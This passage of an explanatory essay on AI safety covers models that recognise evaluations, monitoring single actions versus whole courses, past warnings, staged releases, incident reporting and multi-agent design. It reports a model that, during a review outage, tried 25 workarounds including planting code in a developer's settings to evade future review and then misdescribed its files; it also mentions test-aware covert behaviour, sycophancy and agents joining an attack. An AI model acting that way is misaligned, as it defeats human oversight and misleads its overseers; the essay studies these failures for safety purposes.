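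If a model with those two rates suspected a test a fifth of the time, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour would be 36 percent instead of 39. If it always suspected a test, the measured rate would be 15 percentage points too low. But the suspicion may not be what made the model safer, since more obvious hazards could both look like tests and be easier to refuse. Suspicion can also make a model less safe. One model reasoned that it should perhaps refuse to pour a liquid, then wrote that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured it.

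Experiments that change a model's reasoning give mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, doing so had little or no effect on the models' answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that when OpenAI trained models not to scheme, covert behaviour fell but the models became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. The paper concludes that developers should limit their safety claims to the conditions they have tested.

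### Checks on actions and checks on courses

Many safeguards examine an AI agent's actions one at a time. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives an example of what this can miss. Reading an internal document is safe, and so is sending an email. But an agent that reads a document containing passwords and then sends an email may have leaked the passwords.

A check can catch this only if it takes into account what the agent has already done. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a check that estimates the probability that an agent's next action would break a rule. The check bases this estimate on which agent is acting, its course so far, the action it proposes and the state of the organisation.

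A check on a group of agents would have to look at their combined actions as well as each agent's own. Suppose a company stops any agent that sends more than 100 files outside the company. If 1,000 agents each send 50, none of them breaks the rule, but 50,000 files leave the company.

In *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* (Peiris, 2026), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the astrophysicist Hiranya Peiris argues that even these checks are not enough, because they look for dangers that someone has listed in advance, while an agent can invent a new route to disaster. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are about 10 trillion ten-step sequences, too many for anyone to list.

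Peiris's main example comes from an Anthropic safety report. A developer asked a model to move some code, but the system that reviewed the model's commands had an outage, which blocked routine work. The model tried 25 workarounds over about 70 steps instead of reporting the outage. It began by rephrasing commands and ended by trying to plant code in the developer's personal settings, which could have let it avoid the review in later sessions. When the developer asked what it was doing, it wrongly replied that the files it had created were "blocked or benign".

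The case is weaker evidence than Peiris suggests. The check on single actions was not working, so it could not have stopped the later steps, and tampering with someone's settings looks suspicious even in isolation. The developer became concerned after noticing that the model was working outside its assigned folder. A rule against leaving the folder would have covered any workaround that involved leaving it, even one that nobody had predicted. Such limits work less well when each step stays within bounds and the steps are harmful only in combination.

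*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes prohibiting very long sequences of optimised actions, because nobody can be certain that thousands or millions of individually harmless steps will be harmless in combination. Under such a ban, nobody would need to recognise which sequences are dangerous. But the ban would also rule out a lot of useful work, and many agents with short tasks could still do harm as a group.

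Checks on whole courses of action also raise false alarms. Suppose 1 course in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 1 percent of the safe ones. In a million courses, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 safe ones. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real, so staff who investigate them will soon expect the next one to be false.

### How good have early warnings been?

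A kind of failure is easier to foresee than a particular instance of it. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before April 2025, but they didn't foresee that the update they released that month would make their model sycophantic.

Foreseeing the kind of outcome is sometimes enough. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink the ship. But someone deciding whether to stop a particular test or recall a particular model needs to know more.

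The table compares some early warnings with what happened later. The last row covers GPT-2, an early language model whose full version OpenAI at first withheld.

| Warning | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Zhu Xi, before 1958: killing sparrows will bring pests | Insects spread, and harvests fell most where sparrows had been best suited to live |
| Wiener, 1960: a machine could win by its rules and destroy the country it served | GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike to win on the last turn, but only in a simulation |
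| Hardin, 1968: people who share a resource will ruin it without state control or private property | Some did, but Ostrom found many groups that managed well |
| Manheim, 2018: failures among AI agents will become more disruptive | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, 2019: people could misuse GPT-2 to produce deceptive text | OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model nine months later |

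Zhu's warning was the most useful because it specified the action, the harm and a precedent. Manheim's was right about the direction but gave no date or mechanism that would have helped OpenAI's staff in July 2026. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 had no deadline, which makes it hard to refute. It may have been early rather than wrong, since people later used stronger models to write spam and propaganda.

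These five cases can't show how often warnings come true, because people remember the warnings that preceded a disaster and forget most of the others. Hindsight also makes the right warning look clearer than it was. Perrow notes that when operators face a baffling set of faults, no one can say what they should have done until afterwards. OpenAI's alarm of 27 June may likewise look more decisive now than it did at the time. To judge warnings fairly, researchers would have to record all of them in advance, with dates and probabilities, and count every one.

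Some warnings turn out wrong because people act on them, as Merton pointed out. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. The repairs surely prevented some failures, but countries that had spent much less also had few problems, so it is hard to tell how bad things would have been without them.

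### Ways of looking ahead

Researchers can try to produce a collective failure in a simulation before it happens in reality. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with exact rules for how agents interact, checking whether the harm appears, and then changing one rule at a time. They built a small social network in which AI agents read a shared news feed. They could vary each story's like count and its position in the feed to test which of the two made agents flock to the same stories.

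If a simulation produces the harm, the rules chosen for it are enough to cause that harm in the simulation, but something else may cause it in the real world. Pierucci and colleagues describe checking simulations against real data as the central problem for this kind of research. This check is hardest for a catastrophe, since there may be no data until it has happened.

With a *staged release*, a developer gives a system to a few users first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, a first stage of 10,000 uses has a 63 percent chance of revealing it, and probably only one or two people will be harmed. But a small stage can't reveal harm that begins only above a threshold. If a shared service fails when 200 agents use it heavily, a trial with 100 agents will always look safe. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o had a different weakness, which was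 that its users liked the flattery. Returning to an earlier version may also take much longer than it did with GPT-4o once customers have reorganised their work around a system.

Incident reporting helps people learn from failures elsewhere. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misinterpreted a report from air traffic control and used a confusing map. Investigators found that United Airlines had already warned its pilots of the hazard through an internal reporting programme, which TWA lacked. The following year, the United States set up a national system that eventually received more than 4,000 reports a year. An earlier attempt had failed because pilots and controllers didn't support it. The new system succeeded because it offered them immunity in all but extreme cases and because NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, supervised it.

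AI companies have no reporting system with a comparable record, although OpenAI and Google have published detailed accounts of some of their failures. A shared system might have helped OpenAI connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents sooner. But companies have reasons to stay silent. When Perrow asked chemical firms about their accidents, the usual answer was "We do not want to wash our dirty linen in public." Reporting also works best when small failures come before large ones, and some catastrophes may happen without any smaller failures first.

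A *safety case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required one for offshore oil platforms. Developers have to state their assumptions in a safety case, so others can look for gaps. Anthropic's risk reports serve a similar purpose, and METR's criticism of the August report shows that outside reviewers can find things to correct. But developers rely mainly on tests for their evidence, according to Li and colleagues, so small samples and models that recognise tests weaken safety cases too. An organisation can also document a risk carefully and then accept it, as the shuttle's 3,000 waivers show.

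### Designing the shared setting

Even when people can't predict which interactions will go wrong, they can limit how far the damage spreads. Pierucci and colleagues argue that safety depends on both the individual agents and the design of the setting they share. Designers choose which agents can communicate, what each can see and remember, whether they act in turn or all at once, and which tools they have. Air traffic control is safe largely because of similar design choices, such as dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft apart.

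Experiments with AI agents support this view. Models that almost always acted selfishly in basic games mostly cooperated when software enforced their contracts. In the Hugging Face incident, giving each agent its own software store would have removed the message board, whatever the agents wanted, though they might still have found another channel.

Separating agents so that they can't communicate also stops them from dividing up a large job or warning one another. Fishers who couldn't talk, for example, overused their lake. New rules and barriers can also interact in unexpected ways, which was Perrow's objection to safeguards in general. Dulac and colleagues would answer that a simpler system with fewer connections avoids this problem, but such a system usually does less or runs less efficiently, so a company under competitive pressure has a reason not to choose it.

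The approach also needs someone with authority over the whole setting. OpenAI could have redesigned its software store at any time, but nobody has the same control over the open internet, where agents from many companies meet, or over a crisis between two nuclear powers.
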